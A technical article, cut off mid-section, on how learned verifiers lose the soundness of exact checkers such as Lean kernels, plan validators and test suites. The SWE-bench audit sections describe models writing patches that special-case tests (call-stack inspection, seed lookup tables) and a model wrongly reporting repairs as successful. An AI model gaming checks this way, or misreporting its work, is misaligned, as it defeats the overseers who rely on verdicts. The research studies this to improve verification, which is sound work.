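# Soundness lost when exact checkers are replaced by learned approximations

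## What exact checkers guarantee and where they fall short

An exact checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output meets a written specification. Examples include proof checkers, plan validators and software test suites. People value exact checkers mainly for soundness. A sound checker accepts only outputs that are correct under the specification, so anyone can rely on an accepted proof or plan without knowing who or what produced it.

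AI developers train neural networks on the verdicts of exact checkers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model produces answers, a program checks each one, and the training algorithm makes accepted answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as a principal method for improving the reasoning of language models. A second network can also learn to predict the checker's verdicts from outputs labelled as accepted or rejected. This network can be faster than the checker and covers tasks for which nobody has written one. But its approval is a prediction that can be wrong, so it doesn't provide the checker's guarantee. How much is lost depends on how much the exact checker guaranteed.

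### A validator for Blocksworld plans

Blocksworld is a toy problem in automated planning. A robot hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can act, and effects, which describe what the action changes. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

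Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A correct plan has six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

A plan validator starts from the initial state and checks each action's preconditions in order. If the preconditions hold in the current state, it applies the action's effects and moves on to the next action; otherwise it stops and rejects the plan. After the last action, it accepts the plan only if the goal holds in the final state. A plan that opens with "pick up A" fails at step one, because C is on top of A. A plan that unstacks C and then tries to pick up B fails at step two, because the hand still holds C. Planning researchers use a validator named VAL, which reads plans written in PDDL, the field's usual language for describing actions and goals.

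The specification here consists of the action descriptions, the initial state and the goal. Relative to that specification, the validator is sound and also complete, meaning that it accepts every correct plan. A validator can have one property without the other. If it rejected all plans longer than six steps, it would still be sound but no longer complete, because a roundabout plan of eight steps can also reach the goal. If the programmer forgot to include the check that the hand is empty, the validator would still accept every correct plan, but it would be unsound because it would also accept some impossible ones.

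Two rates measure how far a checker falls short of these ideals. In what follows, S(x) = 1 if output x meets the specification, and V(x) = 1 if the checker accepts it.

- The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts, P(V = 1 | S = 0).
- The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, P(V = 0 | S = 1).

Suppose a faulty validator receives 60 incorrect plans and 40 correct ones. If it accepts 3 of the incorrect plans and rejects 4 of the correct ones, its false positive rate on that set is 5% and its false negative rate is 10%. Soundness is stronger than a false positive rate of zero on some test set, because it requires that V(x) = 1 implies S(x) = 1 for every possible x, including plans nobody has tried.

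None of this protects against a badly written goal. Suppose the person setting the problem typed "A on B" and forgot "B on C". The validator now correctly passes a plan that leaves C on the table and puts A on B. We therefore need a third quantity, I(x), which is 1 if the output does what people wanted. A specification error is a difference between S and I, while a verdict error is a difference between V and S. Much of the literature compares V with I directly. Gupta and Joshi define both rates against the reward that the designer intends, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a study of faulty reward programs, uses the intended meaning of the task. False positives defined this way include both kinds of error, which have different causes and fixes.

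### Proof kernels and test suites

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which mathematicians write definitions and proofs in something close to a programming language. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks a proof by determining whether the term has the type. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, small enough for people to audit. The rest of the system, including the automation that searches for proofs, can be faulty without harm because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. For the same reason, a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust it.

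The kernel's guarantee depends on the logic being consistent and the program having no bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent relative to standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. It also reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, over its whole release history. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets someone prove a false statement. A single such proof would void the guarantee for every theorem, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

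Several soundness bugs came to light in Lean 4 in 2026. In release notes of 22 July, Lean (2026) reported one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. Six days later Lean fixed a more serious one, in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. This bug got past comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, reposted on the forum Tildes, recounts how a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, exploited two unrelated bugs to pass both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. In September Lean announced fixes for three further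 soundness issues, all found by adversarial testing with AI.

In these cases an exact checker gave wrong verdicts, which is a fair objection to treating a kernel as infallible. Unlike a neural network's errors, each had a cause that a programmer could locate in the code, and a patch removed it. Users can then recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel or with a second one that does not share the bug.

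By Lean's description, the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition is "sound but incomplete", so it can miss an equality that holds.

A test suite is a much weaker check because it only runs a program on a fixed list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding models, takes a bug report from a real open-source project and asks for a patch. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes, the benchmark applies the patch and runs the test files that the project changed when it fixed the bug. If they pass, the patch counts as correct. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI curated, uses the same rule. The Blocksworld validator can follow its plan from start to finish because the plan has one starting state, but a repaired program has to work on an unlimited number of inputs,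 and the suite tries only a few. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen these tests, calls passing them a necessary but insufficient condition for a correct patch.

### A language model proposes, a checker disposes

Exact checkers can reject bad candidates, but something else has to supply the candidates. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to supply them and external programs to accept or reject them.

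In their loop, the language model generates a candidate plan from the problem description, and a bank of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, with VAL checking PDDL plans and other programs checking budgets, timing or code. Soft critics assess style or fit with the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt for the model, which can range from a bare "try again" to a full list of faults. The loop repeats until a plan passes all the hard critics or the rounds run out. People are not involved in this inner loop. A domain expert helps settle the action descriptions once per domain, and the user completes the specification once per problem.

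The system's soundness comes from the hard critics. Its completeness depends on the language model, since the system can't return a correct plan that the model never generates. With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, and to 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for actions and objects, but every plan the system returned there had passed VAL and was correct under the action descriptions. These percentages come from language models of 2023 and 2024 and don't indicate how current ones would perform, but the argument about where soundness comes from doesn't depend on them.

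An exact checker guarantees correctness only relative to its specification. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model may help write the action descriptions that VAL uses, and a human expert corrects them. If both overlook a precondition, VAL will not check it in any later plan.

Developers can replace the exact part of this loop in three ways. One is to use a learned verifier, a neural network trained to predict whether an output is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is possible in principle for plans if soundness is not required. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) reports that in the group's earlier experiments, performance got worse when language models were simply asked to check their own plans, because they produced both false positives and false negatives.

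Some checkers test a plan by running it in a hand-written program that simulates the environment. A learned simulator replaces that program with a network trained on records of the environment to predict the next state. In Blocksworld, the network would predict where the blocks are after each move, so the checker would compare the goal with predicted positions that could be wrong.

The remaining option is to train the policy, the model that produces the plans, until it runs without a checker. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using the plans that pass the checks in their loop as training data. Kambhampati regards such fine-tuning as producing approximate retrieval from memory, though he and others have since argued that newer reasoning models learn part of the verifier's signal. Either way, no program checks the plan before someone carries it out.

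### Wrong patches that pass the tests

To measure what these replacements lose, we need to know how good the exact checkers were. For test suites, the most careful figures come from Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. The model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which is the fix the project adopted. Rajan ran the model's patches against the tests and compared those that passed with the gold patch, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 more inputs.

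On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. The first version of the paper gave 28.6%, which other authors quote as 28.5%. Rajan corrected the figure after finding that, on three of the 14 tasks he had originally counted, the only passing patches he had treated as wrong were the gold patch or trivial rewordings of it.

Some of the surviving patches blatantly special-case the tests. One inspects the call stack and skips the fix only inside the two test functions. Another sets encryption variables only for the literal file names that appear in the test.

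The rate depends heavily on the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 it rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, and it was 32.0% when the prompt withheld the gold patch. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong, since a bug can have more than one good fix. The figures drop to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when a patch counts as wrong only if it differs from the gold patch on an input the bug report describes. The tasks come from 2 of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, so none of these numbers is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

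Newer benchmarks still accept some wrong patches. Rajan found exploitable tasks in 23 of 100 sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had released after 404 hours of repairs, and in 9 of 112 from DeepSWE. Models that are only trying to score well produce fewer wrong patches than a deliberate attacker does. Rajan's review of 1,344 passing patches from five top models on DeepSWE confirmed 12 as wrong, which is a lower bound. TestJack, another audit, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used different models and a different rule for confirming an error, so the true rate on that benchmark remains unsettled.

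Stricter tests can catch more incorrect patches, but they can also reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews the SWE-ABS project, whose strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. Before that evaluation, the project's developers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which the new tests required some peculiarity of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Rajan saw a more extreme form of this problem when a language model wrote the additional tests, as 61.9% of those that ran to a verdict failed on the reference patch itself. The original suites also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them do so, but it had picked tasks on which models performed inconsistently, and the share across all 500 is probably much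 lower.

In the terms of the Blocksworld example, nearly all of this is specification error. The tests are the written specification, and the test runner correctly reports whether a patch passes them, but the set of programs that pass differs from the set people wanted.

### Formal statements that miss their meaning

A proof covers every case of its statement, so a proof checker has no sampling problem, but the statement itself can still be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems that people and language models had translated into Lean. Researchers use these collections to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Automatic tools checked 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all, and reported 4,833 findings.

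That figure counts findings, not broken problems. Most findings are warnings about suspicious patterns, one problem can trigger several, and the 13 versions overlap. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem, and 208 of those are in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without any error message. Other faults are logical. In one problem from the benchmark CombiBench, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the translation included the assumption that no smaller number was a period. Under the definition in use, 0 always counted as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any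 statement could be proved from them.

Such faults can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Statements weaker than the intended problem raise scores instead. The AI system Aristotle resolved Problem 124 from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was easier than the problem Erdős had meant.

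The kernel made no mistake in any of these cases. A separate fault, in the software around the kernel, affected Lean versions before 4.20.0. A proof-search command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this. This was a verdict error of the evaluation pipeline as a whole.

Careful curation reduces specification errors but does not seem to eliminate them. The FormalConjectures repository, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections to mistranslated statements by 2 October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

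### Correct answers that checkers reject

Most RLVR on mathematics uses a simpler program than a proof checker. It extracts the final answer from the model's text, normalises it and compares it with a reference answer. Requiring the two answers to be mathematically equal is simple and, if the reference is right, sensible, so the errors come from how the program compares them.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four such checkers without human grading. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is certain to be a false negative. The tests produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers and unusual formats. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the equivalent answers it was supposed to handle, and the worst accepted 53.8%. Two settings of the same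 software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

Few of the failures came from hard mathematics. For one setting of that library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of them. Xin also distinguishes rejecting an answer from returning no verdict. One checker, built on the algebra package SymPy, gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and judged the rest correctly. Its handling of wrong answers had a worse defect. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. An average error rate would hide this sharp boundary, and a model in training could learn to exploit the range where wrong answers are accepted.

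Xin's rewrites do not occur in real model outputs at the rates she tested, so her percentages do not translate into lost benchmark points. But studies of real outputs also find that checkers reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers recognised fewer than 60% of the correct answers on a dataset with more varied answer formats. These checkers are incomplete but close to sound. In the work that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct.

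### Which errors a replacement cures

A network trained to imitate a checker learns from the checker's verdicts, so it also learns the mistakes in the specification. Rajan's audit shows how these mistakes get into training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts at programming tasks, each kept because its final patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and compared their results with those of the reference fixes. Of the 873, 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the bug report describes. A language model reviewing those differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels. One patch in the training data recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

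Language models can also help with specification errors by reviewing the specification. For the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset, researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for mistakes. The models found errors in the translation of 11 papers, and for another 7 they found assumptions missing from the published theorem. Human reviewers confirmed and fixed the problems. If a model raises a false alarm, reviewers spend some time reading it, and the kernel still determines whether a proof is valid.

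Replacing an exact checker with a learned one does harm through wrong verdicts, and Rajan's repair experiment isolates this effect unusually well. For each wrong patch, a language model wrote a new test meant to block it. Running the test on both patches shows exactly whether it works, since the gold patch should pass and the wrong patch should fail. Rajan's pipeline instead asked a language model for the verdict. The model declared 92 tests successful. Execution could settle 61 of those cases, and the model was wrong in 30 of those 61. In the cleanest run, the model reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

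A learned verifier might still be useful where the exact checker is brittle, since a network should not reject a correct answer because of a trailing full stop, but the evidence so far is mixed. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The language model tested as an alternative wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

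## Why a low error rate is not soundness

A learned verifier learns from examples what a correct answer looks like, so its guarantee depends on the number and source of those examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples different guarantees require. A verifier needs fairly few to be right most of the time, but it can need more than anyone could collect to guarantee that it never accepts a faulty solution.

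### Verifiers that are right on most traces

A verifier in this framework takes a problem and a reasoning trace, which is a sequence of steps towards a solution. For each step, it outputs yes if the step follows from what came before and no if it doesn't. It accepts the trace if every output is yes. Otherwise, the first no marks the faulty step. The framework also covers plans. In Blocksworld, a step would be an action, and it would be faulty if its preconditions didn't hold.

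Training picks one verifier from a set H of candidates, using traces drawn at random from some distribution D. Each training trace carries a label that either confirms it as correct or gives its first faulty step. Balcan and colleagues assume that one of the candidates is perfect, which makes the learner's job easier than it would be in practice. The goal of simple verification is a verifier that errs on at most a share ε of new traces from D. The training sample might be unlucky, so the guarantee may fail with a small probability δ. For a finite set of |H| candidates, this many labelled traces are enough:

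m = (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In the proof, the learner chooses any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training traces. A bad candidate, meaning one with an error rate of ε or more, gets all m traces right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Setting m to the value above brings this bound below δ.

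With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 4.6, and m is about 1,840. With a trillion candidates, m is still only about 3,220. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite sets of candidates, replacing ln|H| with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because ε averages over all traces in D, correct and faulty. Suppose 5% of the traces in D are faulty, and a verifier accepts one in five of those and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 1%, which meets the target, but its false positive rate is 20%.

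Using the verifier can also change which traces it checks. If a language model receives feedback that its fourth step is faulty, it will probably replace that step and resubmit, and it may repeat this until the verifier accepts. The revised traces no longer come from D, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

### The cost of never accepting a faulty trace

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, trustable verification. For most problems drawn from D, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty trace, however it was produced, and accept all or most correct ones. The number of examples needed to learn such a verifier depends on what the learner sees.

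A learner that sees one randomly chosen correct trace for each training problem can stay sound by accepting a new trace only if every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. The perfect verifier is always among those candidates, so the learner never accepts a faulty trace. But it rejects many correct traces at first, and the number of examples needed to fix this can grow in proportion to |H|, the number of candidates, rather than log |H|.

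Consider a worst-case example with one problem and a million candidate verifiers. All possible traces are divided into a million groups of equal size, and each candidate rejects exactly one group. One group, chosen at random, is faulty. A correct trace shows only that its own group is fine, so after 250,000 examples at least 750,000 groups remain untested. A verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept at least a third of those untested groups, and the faulty group is among them with probability at least one third. So 250,000 examples are too few for soundness, although about 1,840 were enough for a 1% error rate.

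The gap widens as the set of candidates grows. A verifier with 1,000 adjustable bits has 2^1000 possible settings. At the same ε and δ, about 70,000 labelled traces would be enough for the simple goal, but the stricter goal would require a number near 2^1000, far more than anyone could collect.

The lower bound applies to some sets of candidates, but others are much easier to learn from. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which gives about a million candidates. The number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms, not the number of candidates. A verifier that allows only the axioms found in correct traces is always sound, and it soon rejects few correct traces. This works because, for any two candidates, the rule that accepts only what both accept is also a candidate. A general-purpose neural network does not have this property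 built in.

More complete training data also removes the problem. If every training problem comes with a short, complete list of its correct traces, the logarithmic formula applies again, with the requirement measured in problems instead of traces. The learner can produce faulty examples by taking each point in a correct trace and adding every next step that isn't on the list. Any faulty trace must leave the list somewhere, so these examples cover every way of going wrong on that problem. Balcan and colleagues mention solvers that follow a fixed search rule and so produce exactly one trace per problem. A complete list is hard to imagine for ordinary mathematical writing, and a valid proof missing from the list would count as faulty.

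Trustable verification requires soundness even on unfamiliar traces, but only for most problems drawn from the distribution D. A verifier trained on school algebra could therefore meet the definition and still accept faulty proofs in topology. Accepting a trace only when every remaining candidate verifier accepts it is safer, because this rule never accepts a faulty trace for any problem, provided that one of the candidates is perfect. However, it may reject every correct trace for an unfamiliar problem.

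### Counting mistakes one at a time

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, drop the training distribution. Traces arrive one by one in any order, including one that an adversary picks. After each verdict, an expert reveals the right answer, and the verifier can update. They measure the total number of mistakes the verifier makes.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, majority voting works well. The verifier keeps every candidate that agrees with the answers so far and follows the majority at each step. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are eliminated, so the verifier makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where H is the initial set of candidates. With a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes.

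If the verifier must never accept a faulty trace, it has to reject a trace whenever even one remaining candidate rejects it. Its only mistakes are then rejections of correct traces, and each may eliminate only the one candidate that rejected the trace. The number of mistakes can therefore reach |H| − 1, or 999,999 in this example, and for some sets of candidates no sound method has a lower worst case.

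Allowing even a few false acceptances sharply reduces the total number of mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* gives a bound for a million candidates of at most 1,413 mistakes if one may be a false acceptance, and at most 181 if two may be. In the worst case for sound methods, where exactly one trace is faulty and nobody knows which, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total to one, because the verifier can accept every trace until the faulty one appears.

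A small number of mistakes would be quite acceptable for many purposes, but a user who needs a particular plan to be correct can't tell whether the verdict on that plan is one of them. The bounds on mistakes also assume that an expert corrects the verifier after each verdict, and there is usually no such expert once the verifier is in use.

### What an acceptance is worth

Even if a verifier's error rates are known and low, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Let p be the solve rate, which is the probability that the policy's answer to a given problem is correct. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f its false positive rate. A random answer is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

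pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05).

| Solve rate p | Correct answers accepted, per 10,000 samples | Wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 samples | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Average samples until one passes | Average samples if f were 0 |
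|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 17.1 | 111 |
| 0.001 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 19.7 | 1,111 |

The verifier is the same in every row, so its acceptance always multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 18 to 999, where an accepted answer is still almost certainly wrong.

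Low solve rates are common on hard problems, even for models with a respectable average. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems but almost never solved 44 of them. Current models solve far more of these problems, but any model's solve rate falls towards zero on problems that are hard enough.

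Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. For 99% of the answers it accepts to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be below about 0.9% if half of the candidate answers are correct, and below about 1 in 110,000 if only 1 in 1,000 are. Confirming such a low rate by testing also takes a large test set, which a proof of soundness does not need. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 110,000, a tester would have to see the verifier reject every one of about 330,000 wrong answers, chosen to resemble those it meets in use.

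### Sampling until something passes

A natural response to a low solve rate is to keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one. With an imperfect verifier, this makes the system more likely to return an answer but doesn't make that answer more reliable. Each sample is a fresh draw with the same p, t and f, so an answer accepted on the 500th attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise states that with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to the verifier's precision.

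Iyengar gives an exact formula for a limited number of samples. The system draws N answers, picks one at random from those that pass, and returns nothing if none does. Writing s = pt + (1 − p)f for the probability that a sample passes, the probability of returning a correct answer is

S_N = (pt/s) (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the probability that at least one sample passes. At p = 0.01, with the same t and f as before, the result is 0.9% for one sample, 7.0% for ten and 15.3% for a hundred. More samples add almost nothing, since the limit is 15.4%. With f = 0, the results are 0.9%, 8.6% and 59.5%, and a thousand samples give 99.99%. Given enough time, a sound verifier makes a weak policy reliable. False negatives then only increase the number of samples needed, provided that the verifier accepts some correct answer that the policy can produce.

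Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit with real programs. They accepted or rejected solutions using the original unit tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They then used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to determine which accepted solutions were correct. Several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite number of samples, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. The models are old, but the argument applies to any pair in which the stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the fraction of the weaker model's passing programs that are correct.

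Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling if a wrong answer does harm. They gave 1 point for accepting a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for accepting a wrong one, and gave 0 for returning nothing. Even when computation was not penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and in some settings it was zero. If a wrong answer loses c points, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when the odds that it is correct are better than c to 1. At p = 0.01, an answer accepted by our example verifier has odds of 18 to 99 of being correct, so sampling loses points on average whenever c exceeds about 0.18. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard ones with low p, so further attempts can lower the total score.

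Some systems filter each step of a solution instead of checking only the finished solution. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the policy gets each next step right half the time. Without filtering, it completes the whole task correctly about once in a million attempts. With an exact checker, which passes every correct step and no wrong one, the policy can redraw each step until it is right, which takes about 40 draws on average. If we replace the exact checker with our example verifier, each accepted step has a 94.7% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.947^20, or about 34%. That is far better than one in a million, but about two out of three finished solutions contain an error that the verifier passed.

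*Verify to Amplify* proves a general version of this. A learned step verifier can greatly improve a weak generator, and the resulting system sometimes returns "I don't know". The bound on how often the system returns a wrong solution depends on the verifier's false acceptances and is zero if there are none. False rejections mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that seemingly harmless errors in a step verifier can still cause catastrophic failures in standard text generation methods.

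### Picking the highest score

Many learned verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. The user can set a strict threshold or use best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A stricter threshold usually lowers both t and f, and raises precision if f falls faster than t.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, worked out how far this can go. An ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold moves from lenient to strict. For a given problem, the solve rate and this curve fully determine the accuracy of both methods. As computation grows without limit, best-of-N and sampling with an ever stricter threshold approach the same ceiling:

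rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Here r is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, where f approaches zero. It measures how much more often correct answers get the very highest scores than wrong answers do. If r = 18, the ceiling at p = 0.01 is again 15.4%. A slope of 1,000 raises it to 91%, but at p = 0.001 the same slope gives a ceiling of only 50%.

The ceiling disappears and accuracy reaches 100% if some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones. At that threshold the verifier is sound for that problem, even though it may reject most correct answers. A system can therefore be reliable with an incomplete verifier, but not with one that has even a small false positive rate at every threshold.

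Before they reach the ceiling, the two methods differ in efficiency. When higher scores are consistently better evidence of correctness, sampling against a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Dorner and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The threshold method did better with few samples, and best-of-N caught up with more. For a few questions, they drew 1,000 answers each and found that the formulas closely matched the measured accuracy. They used the same answers to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate the methods, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the formulas can predict accuracy on a new question.

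In general, it is provably impossible to forecast accuracy with many samples from results with few. Without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Performance at lenient thresholds depends on one end of the verifier's ROC curve and performance at strict thresholds on the other, and we can infer little about one end from the other. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to three samples, but diverged after that.

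Accuracy can fall to zero if some wrong answers score higher than every correct one. If one sample in 1,000 is such an answer, best-of-N picks one about 1% of the time with N = 10 and more than 99% of the time with N = 5,000. More search lowers accuracy here because it is more likely to turn up one of the verifier's mistakes. Training a policy against the verifier is another form of search. Dorner and colleagues prove that under one standard training objective, the best policy approaches the distribution that resampling gives.

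### Error rates that change with the problem

The precision formula is exact for any single problem, as long as p, t and f are the rates for that problem. The table, however, keeps t at 0.9 and f at 0.05 as problems get harder. The real rates may change, and precision on hard problems depends on how the ratio t/f changes. Some hard problems have answers that are easy to check once found, so f could be tiny. On others, wrong answers may look as convincing as correct ones, and t/f could fall towards 1, where acceptance is no evidence that an answer is correct.

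Iyengar's data contradict the assumption of fixed rates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rates at which language-model judges accepted correct and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty. A forecast using average rates predicted that, with 64 samples, nine judgements instead of one would raise accuracy by 10.0 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

The false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the answers, so a rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. With the original HumanEval tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B passed, but 31% of those by GPT-4o did. This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more false positives, because they measure the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of *wrong*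 programs that pass. If a strong model solves 90% of tasks and a weak one 10%, and all correct programs pass, then at Iyengar's two rates about 3% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, against about 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass.

Running several checks in a row helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because in practice the errors overlap. Three independent verifiers like the one in our example would all accept only one wrong answer in 8,000, and requiring all three to agree would raise the precision at p = 0.01 from 15.4% to 98.3%. In Iyengar's data, however, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted slightly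 more wrong answers than a single call did and barely changed accuracy. On GPQA, the same procedure reduced false acceptances by a quarter.

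## Generative verifiers

The judges in Iyengar's experiments were language models that read a question and an answer and replied with a verdict. Researchers call a learned verifier generative if it gives its verdict as text. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a generative verifier or train a model for the job. Either kind can assess work that no program can check, such as a proof in plain English, and can write out its reasons before it decides.

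### Training a model to write verdicts

The usual alternative is a discriminative verifier. It also starts out as a language model, but training turns it into a classifier that outputs a single number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the text output instead. They gave the model a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trained it to predict the next word. The loss for each example is

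- −log p(Yes | problem, solution) if the solution is correct
- −log p(No | problem, solution) if it is incorrect

A generative verifier is trained to predict verdicts using a language model's ordinary training objective. Its score for a new solution is the probability it assigns to the verdict "Yes".

Zhang and colleagues needed examples of written reasoning about solutions, which they call rationales, to teach the verifier to reason before giving a verdict. For the mathematics problems, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the rationales and kept only those whose verdict matched the known correctness of the solution. This filter is weak because a model that guesses gets half of the verdicts right. They therefore gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made real errors easier to spot. The verifier is not given the reference solution in training or in use.

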